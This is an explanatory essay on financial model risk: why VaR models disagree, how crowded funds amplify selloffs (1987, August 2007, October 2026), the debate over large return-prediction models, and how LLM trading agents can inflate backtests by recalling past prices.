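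Their broader concern about fat tails still holds. A bank that reports a VaR 10% too low would stay in the green zone in about 53% of years if returns were normal, but in about 72% if the tail index were 3.3. When extreme losses are spread over a wide range, a slightly lower VaR is exceeded on few extra days. A bank that wants to understate its risk therefore has a reason to hold positions with rare but very large losses.

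### Is disagreement a good measure of model risk?

A high risk ratio doesn't show which model is wrong. After the five losses in the example, EWMA gave a VaR of 6.3% and the moving average 2.5%, a risk ratio of 2.6. If volatility stays at 5%, the correct VaR is 11.6%, so both estimates are too low, the moving average by a factor of almost five. If volatility returns to 1% the next day, the moving average is nearly right and EWMA is 2.7 times too high.

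A low risk ratio can be just as misleading. According to Danielsson and colleagues, the models mostly agreed about JP Morgan shares before the 2008 crisis. The shares' daily volatility then rose from 1.0% to 5.2%, which under a normal distribution raises the 99% VaR from 2.3% to 12.1%. A bank that relied on the risk ratio would have had little warning before the losses began.

Danielsson and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles backtest selection. The models came into common use because they did well in normal times, and people might have dismissed any model that sharply disagreed with the rest. If so, the models agree in calm markets partly because of how the industry chose them. Danielsson and colleagues also point out that crises are too rare to calibrate a model on, since a typical developed country has one about every 43 years. They add that risk is endogenous, meaning that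 traders' reactions to one another help create it.

The ratio also depends on the number of models, because adding one can raise it but never lower it. Suppose every model is right on average and has an independent error of 13%, the figure Danielsson and Zhou found for 1,000 days. The typical ratio would be about 1.16 with two models, 1.39 with six and 1.63 with twenty. Real models share the same data, so their errors are correlated and the ratios should be lower. Still, part of the S&P 500's average of 1.76 may be ordinary estimation error, and ratios from studies with different numbers of models aren't comparable. The standard deviation of the logarithms of the forecasts would also measure disagreement, but it doesn't tend to grow as models are added.

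Danielsson and colleagues limit the problem by including only six industry-standard models that banks use and regulators accept. This is a weaker requirement than making each model pass a VaR backtest on each stock. A stricter rule would probably lower the average ratio by removing models that are persistently wrong for a given asset. It would lower the crisis peaks less, because a model can pass a backtest on calm data and fail later.

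When models disagree, Danielsson and colleagues oppose averaging the forecasts and ask instead for confidence intervals around each one. One user may want a stable forecast, another a quick response to structural breaks, and a third an accurate picture of extreme losses, and an average suits none of them particularly well. *Risk models-at-risk* (2014) instead proposes adjusting each forecast using the model's record in VaR backtests.

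In an earlier version of the paper, Danielsson and colleagues also said that the probability used in a risk measure should match the event that matters. Even if all six models agreed on the correct daily 99% VaR, it would measure a loss that occurs two or three times a year and provide little information about a crisis that comes once in several decades.

### Machine-learning risk models

Machine learning adds new risk models without clearly replacing the old ones. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) compares machine-learning models with the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, a simple regression that forecasts volatility from its averages over the past day, week and month. For VaR, the machine-learning models at best matched HAR when they had the same inputs, and did substantially better only when they had more predictors.

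The comparison uses a quantile score, which avoids one weakness of counting exceptions. For a 1% VaR, the penalty is 1% of the distance between the return and the forecast threshold when the return is above the threshold, and 99% of that distance when it is below. The score therefore penalizes setting the VaR too high, and it penalizes a huge loss more than a narrow exception.

*Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (2024) applies the same kind of score, where lower is better, to 92 assets from January 2015 to September 2023. At the 1% level, the best version of the AI model averaged 0.062, the same as GAS, an established statistical model that updates its parameters after each return. Student-t GARCH averaged 0.068, but its median was also 0.062, so a minority of assets accounted for its worse average. On its worst asset, GARCH scored 0.144, compared with 0.097 for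 the AI model.

Average scores over almost nine years don't show whether the models agreed in the worst weeks. Two models can have the same average score even if one raises its risk estimate too slowly when a crisis begins and the other keeps its estimate too high after the crisis ends. A bank that replaced GAS with the AI model might see no change in average accuracy and still get a very different VaR on a particular day.

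Learned models from the same family can also disagree. *Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks* (2025) compares several algorithms that learn a network of relationships between variables, and uses them to forecast stressed VaR, which is calibrated to a period of market stress. Small differences in the algorithms' one-day forecasts could change which days were included in the stressed period, and therefore the final risk figure. Historical simulation, which banks often use, was among the less accurate methods.

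A useful test of the risk ratio would check whether it predicts forecast errors better than volatility alone does. Ramdowar (2026) ran this kind of test in *When AI Advisors Agree*, using return forecasts from seven AI advisors, all versions of Google's Gemini with different investment approaches. The data came from the research platform of Ramdowar's own company and covered 232 assets in four overlapping periods of 2026.

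Once Ramdowar controlled for past volatility and a few other characteristics, disagreement among the advisors had no detectable relationship with the size of the forecast error. The average error was 10.31 percentage points for the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement and 21.05 points for the quarter with the most. Predicting no price change gave similar errors for the same two groups, 9.89 and 21.15 points. The advisors disagreed most about volatile assets, whose returns were hard for anyone to forecast.

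The design made it hard to detect an added benefit. Half of the combined forecasts were within 3.2 percentage points of zero, so their errors could differ only slightly from those of a no-change forecast. The advisors also shared one family of models, so they were likely to make some of the same mistakes. The six risk models of Danielsson and colleagues differ more in their methods, but they are all estimated from the same 1,000 days.

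## Can using a model change the market it describes?

Banks and funds that rely on similar models can change the prices those models forecast. If a price fall raises everyone's estimate of risk at once, they may sell together and push the price down further. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use the term for risk from shocks that the financial system itself generates or amplifies. Exogenous shocks come from outside the system. Endogenous risk appears when traders react to the market and their reactions also move it.

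Danielsson and Shin compare this to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so much on its opening day in June 2000 that it had to close for more than 18 months. Each footstep pushes slightly sideways. If a thousand people walk independently, the pushes mostly cancel out, and the chance that everyone falls into step is close to zero. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which moved it further. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then rose sharply with ten more.

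Danielsson and Shin also compare roulette with poker. Past spins are a good guide to a roulette wheel because the bets don't affect it, whereas the outcome in poker depends on what the other players do. They think treating a market like roulette does little harm while traders hold diverse positions, but becomes dangerous when many traders hold the same ones.

A backtest replays recorded prices and assumes the strategy's own trades would not have changed them. That assumption is reasonable for one small fund, but not for a strategy that many large funds have copied.

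### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments could not safely use past statistical relationships to predict the effects of a new policy, an argument now called the Lucas critique. The relationships depend on how people behaved under the old policy, and people adapt when the policy changes. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. But if a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, workers would come to expect it and demand higher wages, and the relationship would weaken or vanish.

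Danielsson made a similar argument about risk models in *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001; published in the *Journal of Banking and Finance* in 2002). He started from Goodhart's law, the claim that any statistical relationship breaks down when policymakers use it, and added a corollary: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." He compared risk models with the economic models that failed in the 1970s, because both assumed that using the model would not change how people behaved.

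His main example is the Russian crisis of 1998. Most financial institutions used similar risk models, estimated on relatively calm years. When the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40, many institutions breached their risk limits and sold those assets together. An institution whose limit kept a position's dollar volatility constant would have had to sell 60% of that position.

The corollary is too strong as a general law. One small bank can use a model for regulatory purposes without changing the market. Breakdowns can also happen without regulation, since Danielsson acknowledges that it played no direct role in the 1987 crash. The number of traders who respond in the same way and the size of their trades relative to the market matter more.

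### How a VaR limit can spread selling

Suppose a fund's one-day VaR may not exceed $10 million. If the VaR is 2% of the position, the fund can hold $500 million. If the measured VaR doubles to 4%, it can hold only $250 million and must sell the other $250 million. In the EWMA model, which gives the most weight to recent days, a single daily move of about 6% is enough to double the estimate. (For simplicity, this ignores the effect of that first move on the value of the position.)

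Now suppose several identical funds hold the same asset, and every $1 billion of sales lowers its price by 1%. After the first round of sales, each fund updates its EWMA estimate and recalculates how much it can hold.

| Number of funds | Price fall from first sales | VaR after first sales | Second sale by each fund | Total price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 3.9% | none | 0.25% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 4.1% | $2 million | 2.5% |
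| 50 | 12.5% | 8.1% | $96 million | 16.7% |

With ten funds, the selling almost stops after the first round, but with 50, the first sales double the VaR again and force a large second round. The price falls more than six times as far, with only five times as many funds. A backtest on data from a period when few funds used the rule would not show this effect, so the VaR limit would look like sensible protection.

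The example assumes that every fund uses the same model and that no new buyers appear. If a fund used a simple moving average over 1,000 days, the same 6% move would raise its VaR from 2% to only 2.05%, so it would have to sell very little. Disagreement between models, which is greatest in crises, can therefore limit forced selling. A regulator that required every bank to use the most accurate model might make the market less stable.

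Regulators can also relax a limit during a crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, UK authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% market fall. Danielsson and Shin point out that this kind of relief reduces forced selling. But it also lets weakened insurers keep risks they may not be able to afford.

### Portfolio insurance and the yen

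Before the 1987 crash, portfolio insurers used a strategy that relied on other traders to buy. They sold shares or futures as the market fell and bought them back as it rose. This imitated a put option, which limits losses by giving its owner the right to sell at a fixed price.

About $100 billion, around 3% of the stock market's value, followed formal programmes of this kind. According to Danielsson and Shin, the market fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. Under the programmes, the insurers should have sold about $12 billion over those days, but they had sold only about $4 billion. That left roughly $8 billion to sell when the market opened on Monday 19 October, the day of the crash. The strategy had worked well in calmer markets, so a backtest on those years would have assumed that an insurer could always find a buyer.

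The dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen over two days in October 1998, then recovered to 119. It lost about 15% against the yen that week, but less than 2% against the German mark. Danielsson and Shin attribute the difference to investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy dollar assets and were rushing to repay. If news about the US economy had caused the fall, the dollar should have weakened against both currencies, although news from Japan could have moved the yen alone.

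### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several successful quantitative hedge funds suffered record losses. The funds had bought hundreds of stocks and bet against hundreds of others, so a general fall in the market should not have hurt them much. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of month-to-date losses between 5% and 30%.

Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better.

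| August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy lost 6.85% in three days, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 volatility, and then regained most of it in one day. Many real funds had borrowed to enlarge their positions, which multiplied their losses. Cutting risk made matters worse for some of them, because a fund that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have recovered only about 3% on Friday instead of 5.9%.

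Khandani and Lo infer that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, and that this hurt others with similar portfolios. The losses were concentrated among quantitative funds, and a general fall can't explain them because the market as a whole rose on the first two days. The rebound also suggests forced selling. A seller who urgently needs cash can push prices away from their usual relationships, but prices should recover once the selling stops. We wouldn't expect such a quick recovery if the strategy had permanently stopped working. Khandani and Lo suggest that the first seller may have needed cash to cover losses on credit investments.

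Competition had probably made the funds more fragile. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006. By 2006, a fund would have needed positions about nine times as large to earn the same return on its capital. Khandani and Lo argue that funds borrowed more as profits shrank, which left them less able to survive a loss.

They also say that the strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when LTCM was failing, and conclude that different markets had since become more closely connected. But in their own figures, the strategy lost 1.62% on 31 August 1998 and gained 6.59% the next day, which looks like a brief version of the same pattern.

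In a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to study the timing of the losses. They found signs that funds had been selling similar portfolios since July. They also found that market makers, who normally profit by buying what others are in a hurry to sell, seemed to have cut back from 8 August. The losses therefore probably came from both heavier selling and a shortage of buyers. Khandani and Lo call these conclusions speculative because all their evidence is indirect.

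They quote the analyst Rothman, who concluded at the time that the funds' risk models had mostly understated the danger. Nobody had calibrated the models for a market where quantitative funds were a source of contagion.

### The losses of 2025 and 2026

Trend followers, which buy assets that have been rising and bet against those that have been falling, did badly in 2025. Mannix (2025), in *Trend followers search for answers after a year to forget*, points to their vulnerability to sudden reversals. Quantitative equity funds also struggled in the summer of 2025, but their losses came gradually.

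Most of the figures for 2026 come from Goldman Sachs's prime brokerage, which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, so they cover only its clients. The funds sold $23 billion of technology stocks during an abrupt retreat in July. On 28 July, human stock pickers, systematic funds (which trade by algorithm) and multi-strategy funds all lost more than 0.8%. According to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), this never happened between the Covid crash and the end of 2025, but it happened three times in 2026, on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October. Closer links between the funds may explain the increase, but higher volatility alone would also make such days more common.

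The largest losses came in October, as investors began to doubt that heavy spending on AI would pay off. Reuters' *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell* (2026) reports that systematic long-short funds lost 2% in the week to 23 October, which left them down 1.1% for the month but up 18.7% for the year. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* gives their loss for the whole month as 3.6%. If the figures are comparable, the funds lost another 2.5% in the last week of October. Stock pickers lost 3.5% in October, the first month since Goldman's records began in 2016 in which both groups lost more than 3%.

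An index of market-neutral funds, which aim for returns that don't depend on the market's direction, fell 2.48% in October, while the S&P 500 fell 0.87%. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October* attributes the losses to crowded positions in AI stocks, a reversal in stocks that had been rising, and managers' decisions to cut risk. Goldman's data suggest that funds were mainly reducing positions rather than betting on a fall, since sales of existing holdings outnumbered new short sales four to one.

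Some funds avoided the losses. In October, Quantedge gained 7.2%, Citadel's Wellington fund 1.7% and DE Shaw's Composite fund 0.7%, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026). Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) reports that October losses erased the year's gains at quantitative funds in China.

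Volatility-control funds follow nearly the same rule as the fund with a VaR limit, holding fewer shares when measured volatility rises. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that these funds sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and 25 November, as the Nasdaq 100 index of large technology companies moved by 3% to 6% on some days. This is good evidence that volatility led to selling, but it doesn't establish how much the selling then added to volatility, which would depend on how far prices had to fall to attract buyers.

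### Crowding, regime change or overfitting?

The three explanations predict different patterns of loss and recovery.

| Explanation | Losses | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | Sudden, and shared by funds with similar positions even if the wider market is calm | Fast, once forced selling stops |
| Regime change | Last as long as the new conditions, and hit strategies that relied on the old ones | Slow, or none unless the old conditions return |
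| Overfitting | Poor results from the start of live trading, with no reason for unrelated strategies to fail on the same day | None, because there was no real advantage |

August 2007 fits crowding well. October 2026 fits it only partly. Funds with different methods lost money together and cut their positions, but there was no similar rebound within days. The Nasdaq 100 fell by another 6.4% on 5 November, and volatility was still high three weeks later. There was also real news about the companies involved. Meta's shares, for example, fell by 10% in a week after the company indicated it would need to raise more money for AI. Crowding probably made the losses worse, but the market had also changed.

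Overfitting is a poor explanation for the timing, since systematic funds had made large profits in live trading for most of the year. It could still have contributed indirectly if exaggerated backtests encouraged funds to borrow too much.

Crowding and regime change are hard to separate because forced selling raises volatility, which is itself a regime change. Monitoring volatility with a test that detects a rise within a few days can protect one fund, but if every fund sells on that signal, they will all sell at once. In August 2007, a fund that sold on such a signal on Thursday would have missed Friday's rebound.

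Researchers would need the funds' holdings to distinguish the explanations. If crowding caused the losses, the stocks the funds held most heavily should have fallen further than similar stocks they did not hold, and then recovered more when the selling ended.

### Would AI systems sell together?

Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could make this kind of selling faster and more uniform. In columns from 2023 to 2025 on the website Models and Risk, they warn of a "risk monoculture", in which many institutions depend on a few similar AI systems. Systems trained on much the same data may estimate risk in the same way and react alike. Such similarity is most dangerous when each institution is better off doing what the others do, such as selling before the price falls further. Stress that once took days or weeks to develop could then develop in minutes or hours.

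More training data may not solve the problem. Danielsson argues that banks in a severe crisis suddenly switch from pursuing profit to trying to survive, so data from normal times are of little use for predicting what they will do. An AI system trained mostly on normal times has few examples of that switch.

According to the columns, AI could also stabilise markets, depending on the objectives people give it and how severe the shock is. A system that recognised forced selling could buy at a low price and wait. Khandani and Lo found in their second paper that market makers who could hold their positions for longer earned more in August 2007. But waiting requires capital and permission to lose money for several days, and a VaR limit would force a sophisticated system to sell just as it would a simple one.

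Similar systems may also make different trades, because their owners have different goals, time horizons and limits. The disagreement among Ramdowar's AI advisors is only weak evidence of this, since Ramdowar gave them different investment approaches and did not test them in a crash.

The events of October 2026 don't settle the question either. Funds had crowded into the shares of AI companies, and the reports attribute the events to those shared positions rather than to AI systems trading alike. Danielsson and Uthemann's warning about how a crisis could spread is therefore plausible, but it doesn't explain one that has already happened.

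Supervisors could test for this effect before a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend linking the authorities' AI systems directly to those of private firms, partly for stress tests. A supervisor could give several firms' systems the same simulated crash, add up their sales, lower the price accordingly and run the systems again. The second round is essential because, as Danielsson and Shin warn, a stress test can greatly understate losses if it assumes that other traders will not react.

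Danielsson and Uthemann also want central banks to set up emergency lending that starts automatically, because officials may not have time to meet during a crisis that lasts minutes. Central banks would need to set the terms carefully, since firms that know exactly when help will arrive may take more risk beforehand.

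## Do larger models forecast returns better, or only fit the past better?

Researchers disagree about how large return-forecasting models should be. In 2020, Gu, Kelly and Xiu reported that decision trees and neural networks forecast the returns of individual US stocks better than linear regressions, mainly because they captured interactions between predictors. Kelly (2025), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, says such networks have more than 30,000 parameters. But the training data covered thousands of stocks over decades, so observations still far outnumbered parameters.

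In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) argued that a model with far more parameters than observations can forecast returns on the whole stock market better than a small model, and that analysts should use the largest model they can compute.

### Twelve months of data and 12,000 features

Kelly and colleagues forecast monthly US market returns from 1926 to 2020. They used 15 predictors, 14 from Welch and Goyal's study plus the previous month's market return. To enlarge the model without adding new information, they created random features. Each feature is a randomly weighted sum of the 15 predictors, passed through a sine or cosine function. They could create as many features as they wanted by drawing new weights.

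Every month they estimated a regression on the previous 12 months only, with up to 12,000 features, and used the forecast as the size of their position in the market. They used ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients that minimise

average squared error + z × sum of squared coefficients

The penalty z shrinks the coefficients towards zero. If z is almost zero, the regression is called ridgeless. When there are more features than observations, ridgeless regression gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients among all those that fit the data perfectly.

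A small example shows why this can work. Suppose the training data consist of one month with a return of 3%, in which every feature equals 1. A model with one feature fits the month exactly with a coefficient of 3, and a model with nine features can do so with nine coefficients of 1/3. If each feature is independently equally likely to be +1 or −1 the next month, the typical forecast size is 3% for the first model and 1% for the second. With 900 features it is 0.1%. The large model also fits the noise in the training month, but that noise has little effect on its forecasts in unfamiliar conditions. A penalty also prevents an exact fit. With nine features and z = 9, the fitted return is only 1.5%.

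Forecasts are worst at an intermediate model size, where the number of features equals the number of observations. Only one solution then fits the data perfectly, and its coefficients can be huge. For uncorrelated, equally variable features, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, give the squared error that estimation noise adds to a ridgeless forecast as σ²/(γ − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise in returns and γ, which must exceed 1, is the number of features per observation. The added error is 10σ² at γ = 1.1, σ² at γ = 2 and about 0.001σ² at γ = 1,000. Statisticians call this renewed fall in error as the model grows "double descent".

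Kelly and colleagues proved that, past this point, expected performance keeps improving as the model grows, because more features approximate an unknown relationship more closely. The proof assumes that the relationship stays the same. Yang's (2025) seminar slides, *Virtue of Complexity*, contrast this with the case where the true relationship becomes more complex and the model always contains every relevant feature. In that case, the Sharpe ratio tends to fall.

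### How good were the results?

Kelly gives the large model's Sharpe ratio as 0.4, with a t-statistic of 2.9 for the abnormal return, the part that market exposure doesn't explain. The 2022 paper reports an annual improvement of roughly 0.47 over holding the market, with a t-statistic near 3. But over 90 years, a t-statistic of 3 corresponds to an information ratio (the abnormal return divided by its standard deviation) of about 0.3, so the 0.47 looks more like the strategy's own Sharpe ratio.

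Guo and colleagues calculate that the market's Sharpe ratio was 0.51 from 1931 to 2020, so the strategy was not a good replacement for holding shares. It could still have been a useful addition. With an information ratio of 0.3, the best mix of the two would have had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.59.

Most of the models had a clearly negative out-of-sample R². Kelly and colleagues reply that R² is the wrong measure for a trader, and they have a point. If every forecast has the right sign but is ten times too large, R² will be very poor, but the Sharpe ratio will be the same as if the forecasts were the right size.

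### Nagel's momentum explanation

In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) accepts that the strategy made money in the simulation but argues that the model did not learn how to do so from the data. When features outnumber observations, the ridgeless forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training window. Each return's weight depends on how similar the predictors at the start of that month are to today's predictors. With thousands of random features, this similarity is approximately exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between the two sets of predictors.

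Most of the predictors, such as dividends relative to prices, change slowly. If d² grows by 0.1 for each month between two dates, the similarity is 0.82 for last month, 0.30 for six months ago and 0.09 for a year ago. If the predictors become more volatile and d² grows by 0.4 a month, the similarity drops to 0.45 for last month and 0.01 for six months ago. The regression also adjusts for how much the past months resemble one another, but recent returns still get the most weight, and all the weights still shrink in volatile periods. The forecast is therefore close to a momentum rule that takes smaller positions when the predictors are volatile.

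Nagel wrote such a rule directly. It weights the last 12 returns by 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the weighted average by the average variance of the predictors. Nagel compared the rule with the ridgeless model on real and artificial data.

| Data | Information ratio, simple rule | Information ratio, 12,000 features | t-statistic, 12,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.39 | 0.26 | 2.4 |
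| Actual, after controlling for the simple rule | – | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Predictors with randomised changes | 0.39 | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Returns altered so that they tend to reverse | −0.43 | −0.19 | −1.8 |

For the third row, Nagel randomly flipped the sign of each month's unexpected change in each predictor. This destroyed most of the information about the direction of returns but preserved how slowly the predictors move and when they are volatile. Performance hardly changed. For the last row, Nagel added noise to the market's returns so that gains tended to precede losses. A model that learned from its data should have started betting on reversals, or at least stopped betting on momentum. The large model instead kept buying after rises and lost money.

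Kelly and colleagues wrote that the strategy learned to reduce its holdings before recessions, which it did before 14 of the 15 in the sample. Nagel's rule shows a similar tendency without any learning, because it cuts its position whenever the predictors become volatile.

Nagel also calculated how much a model could learn from 12 observations. They can reveal at most 12 directions in a space of 12,000 features, so most of the true relationship can't be learned from them. Under the assumptions Kelly and colleagues used for their own numerical examples, the attainable Sharpe ratio is about 0.02 a year, and it would be only 0.10 if returns contained no noise. The reported results are far higher. The calculation assumes that predictability is spread evenly over the features, and a model could do better if a few directions mattered most.

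Returns may still be predictable. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses regressions with up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on their true predictability. However, an investor can profit only from the predictability that a model learns.

### The missing intercept

Kelly and colleagues left out the intercept, the constant that lets a regression forecast the average return when the predictors are uninformative. Guo and colleagues put it back. With a very large penalty, the 12,000 coefficients shrink almost to zero and the forecast becomes the average return of the past 12 months. Elmore and Strauss (2025), in *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, likewise found a correlation of 97.5% between heavily penalised forecasts and that average.

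The number of features is therefore a poor guide to the size of the model. A better guide is the effective degrees of freedom, which measures how strongly the fitted values respond to the data. A regression on 12 months of data cannot have more than 12 effective degrees of freedom, however many features the analyst creates. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty each month by cross-validation, the median was about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, including one for the intercept.

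Replacing the predictors in each training window with those from a randomly chosen period produced an average Sharpe ratio of 0.43 over 100 experiments, the same as with the real predictors.

These results are less decisive for the original model, which has no intercept. Its forecasts are less similar to the 12-month average. With the penalty Kelly and colleagues preferred, its abnormal return still had a t-statistic of 1.8 after Guo and colleagues controlled for that average. Momentum alone may not explain the model's performance, which fits Nagel's view that the volatility adjustment also matters.

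Guo and colleagues argue that the original model, which has no intercept, approximates one by combining slow-moving features into a near-constant. When they prevented this by subtracting each feature's average within the window, the t-statistic fell from 3.0 to 1.2.

Selection is also a problem, because the preferred penalty had the highest Sharpe ratio on the full sample, which no investor could have known in advance. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation instead reduced the original model's Sharpe ratio from 0.46 to 0.35. The 12,000 coefficients don't count as separate trials, because one regression sets them all, but each penalty and window length the analyst tests does count as one.

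### The defence

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) maintain that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. According to Yang's summary of their main replies, they omitted the intercept on purpose to keep the model from following the momentum effect. Both sides therefore agree that a version with an intercept behaves much like momentum.

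Kelly and Malamud also ran their own test, using artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones but had no connection to returns. The model's forecasting power disappeared. Nagel answers that these artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the test removed the pattern that makes the strategy reduce its positions at the right times. The two tests are compatible, and together they suggest that the timing of volatility in the predictors matters. Nagel acknowledges that this timing may contain real information about returns, but it is still unclear whether the model learned how to use it.

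The experiment with reversals is the most informative on this point. Kelly and Malamud object that Nagel changed the returns without changing the predictors, so the model had no relationship to find. But in that case the model should have earned roughly zero, and it lost money by following momentum. The previous month's return was also one of the 15 predictors, so the model had some information about reversals.

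They describe Nagel's simple rule as a distillation of their model, because Nagel devised it after seeing how the model behaved. This is a fair objection to any claim that investors would have found the rule by themselves, but it doesn't show that the model learned the rule from 12 months of returns.

Another critic, Buncic, changed the method by including an intercept and averaging the forecasts from many random draws before measuring performance, and found that simpler models then had higher Sharpe ratios. Kelly and Malamud respond that an average of many small models is really a large model, and that the simpler models had much lower information ratios. Cartea, Jin and Shi showed that errors in measuring the predictors can make larger models worse. Kelly and Malamud reply that enough added noise will ruin any model.

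### Does a short window adapt to a new regime?

A 12-month window has too few returns to show what kind of market the model is in or whether momentum still works. An autocorrelation estimated from 12 returns has a standard error of about 0.29. If the true autocorrelation is 0.1, an analyst needs about 400 months of returns, or 33 years, before it is two standard errors from zero. The short window does update the momentum rule's inputs every month, and it discards old data quickly, which seems useful if relationships change.

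The evidence is consistent with this. Guo and colleagues split the sample at 1975, following Welch and Goyal, and measured annual Sharpe ratios for models with an intercept.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Average of the past 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 features, ridgeless | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 12,000 features, cross-validated penalty | 0.53 | 0.34 |

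The t-statistic of the ridgeless model's abnormal return fell from 3.6 to 1.0. Nagel similarly finds that almost all the gains came before the 1970s. The information ratios implied by these two t-statistics differ by just under two standard errors, so the evidence for a real change is suggestive but not conclusive. Still, an investor who adopted the strategy in 1975 because of its backtest would have done worse than one who held the market.

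Large models may also be more fragile when the market changes. In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) studied how ridge regressions with random features perform when the link between predictors and returns shifts after training. The signal then has to be stronger for the model to beat a forecast of zero. If the signal weakens after training, the resulting distortion in the model's relative error grows with the number of features. Laguerre recommends estimating the signal's strength and setting a minimum penalty that allows for the signal to weaken.

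A longer training window gives the model a better chance to learn, but it also includes more outdated data. With several decades of data, the model can use earlier periods that resemble the present instead of averaging the last few months. Nagel cites a study by Didisheim, Ke, Kelly and Malamud that applied random features to individual stocks and obtained much higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months of data than with 12, as we would expect if the model is learning something real. Studies of individual stocks also have many returns for each month rather than a single market return. Nagel's criticism of market timing therefore doesn't overturn Gu, Kelly and Xiu's finding, although it is a reason to avoid short training periods.

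### Profits after trading costs

Market timing can be cheap because it requires trades in only one asset, but *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) found little profit to cover trading costs. With 600 random features and 12-month windows, the highest full-sample Sharpe ratio across the settings it tested was 0.3, compared with 0.44 for the market. These figures exclude trading costs, which would be lower for an investor who held the market.

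Costs matter far more when a model picks individual stocks. Suppose a fund holds $100 of stocks it expects to rise and bets against $100 of others. If it replaces every position each month, it trades $400 a month, or $4,800 a year. At a cost of 0.1% per trade, it pays $4.80 a year, nearly 5% of the $100 on each side. At 0.5%, which is plausible for the stocks of very small companies, it pays $24 a year.

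Avramov, Cheng and Metzker reported in 2023 that the profits from deep-learning signals fell considerably when they excluded the smallest companies or companies in financial distress. The strategies also traded often, so trading costs reduced profits further. But the signals retained some value, particularly for choosing which stocks to buy, and continued to work in recent years.

Kelly disputes that the advantage of large models depends on hard-to-trade stocks, and reports the models' Sharpe ratios separately for companies of different sizes. Good results among large companies would answer the objection about small stocks, but the returns would still have to exceed the cost of frequent trading. The main version of Sarkar's system for S&P 500 stocks, for example, earned almost nothing after costs on new data.

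Many models maximise forecast accuracy and ignore trading costs until the end. Jensen, Kelly, Malamud and Pedersen found that such models rely too heavily on short-lived signals in small stocks and perform poorly after costs. They obtained better net results by including trading costs in the objective from the start, so that the model traded only when the expected gain justified the cost.

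## What happens when AI agents search for trading strategies?

An AI agent can run the whole search for a trading strategy. A language model generates a rule, a program backtests it, and the model uses the result to generate another. When Gençay ran such searches in 2026, 100 candidates cost about $2 with one model and $7 with another, and a search took between 28 and 80 minutes. If all 100 were worthless and independent, the best would still have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 on average over five years of data, and the person who asked for a strategy may see only that candidate.

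Language models also create a new kind of leakage, because their training text includes articles about past market moves. An analyst can keep 2022 prices out of the search, but the model may already have been trained on articles about that year's market.

### Memorised history

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares surged after news of a loan. A model trained on both the announcement and the next day's coverage can "forecast" the surge from memory. To detect this, the study prompts a model to state, from recall alone, whether a share rose or fell on a given day, with "unknown" as an allowed answer.

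Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model was given no data, but its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero.

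This kind of memory can inflate a backtest. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, in which the market rose by nearly the same amount. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the 2024 period.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the standard error of a six-month Sharpe ratio is 1.4, and all five agents traded the same group of stocks in the same two periods. Ordinary overfitting by the agents' designers could also have contributed to the decline.

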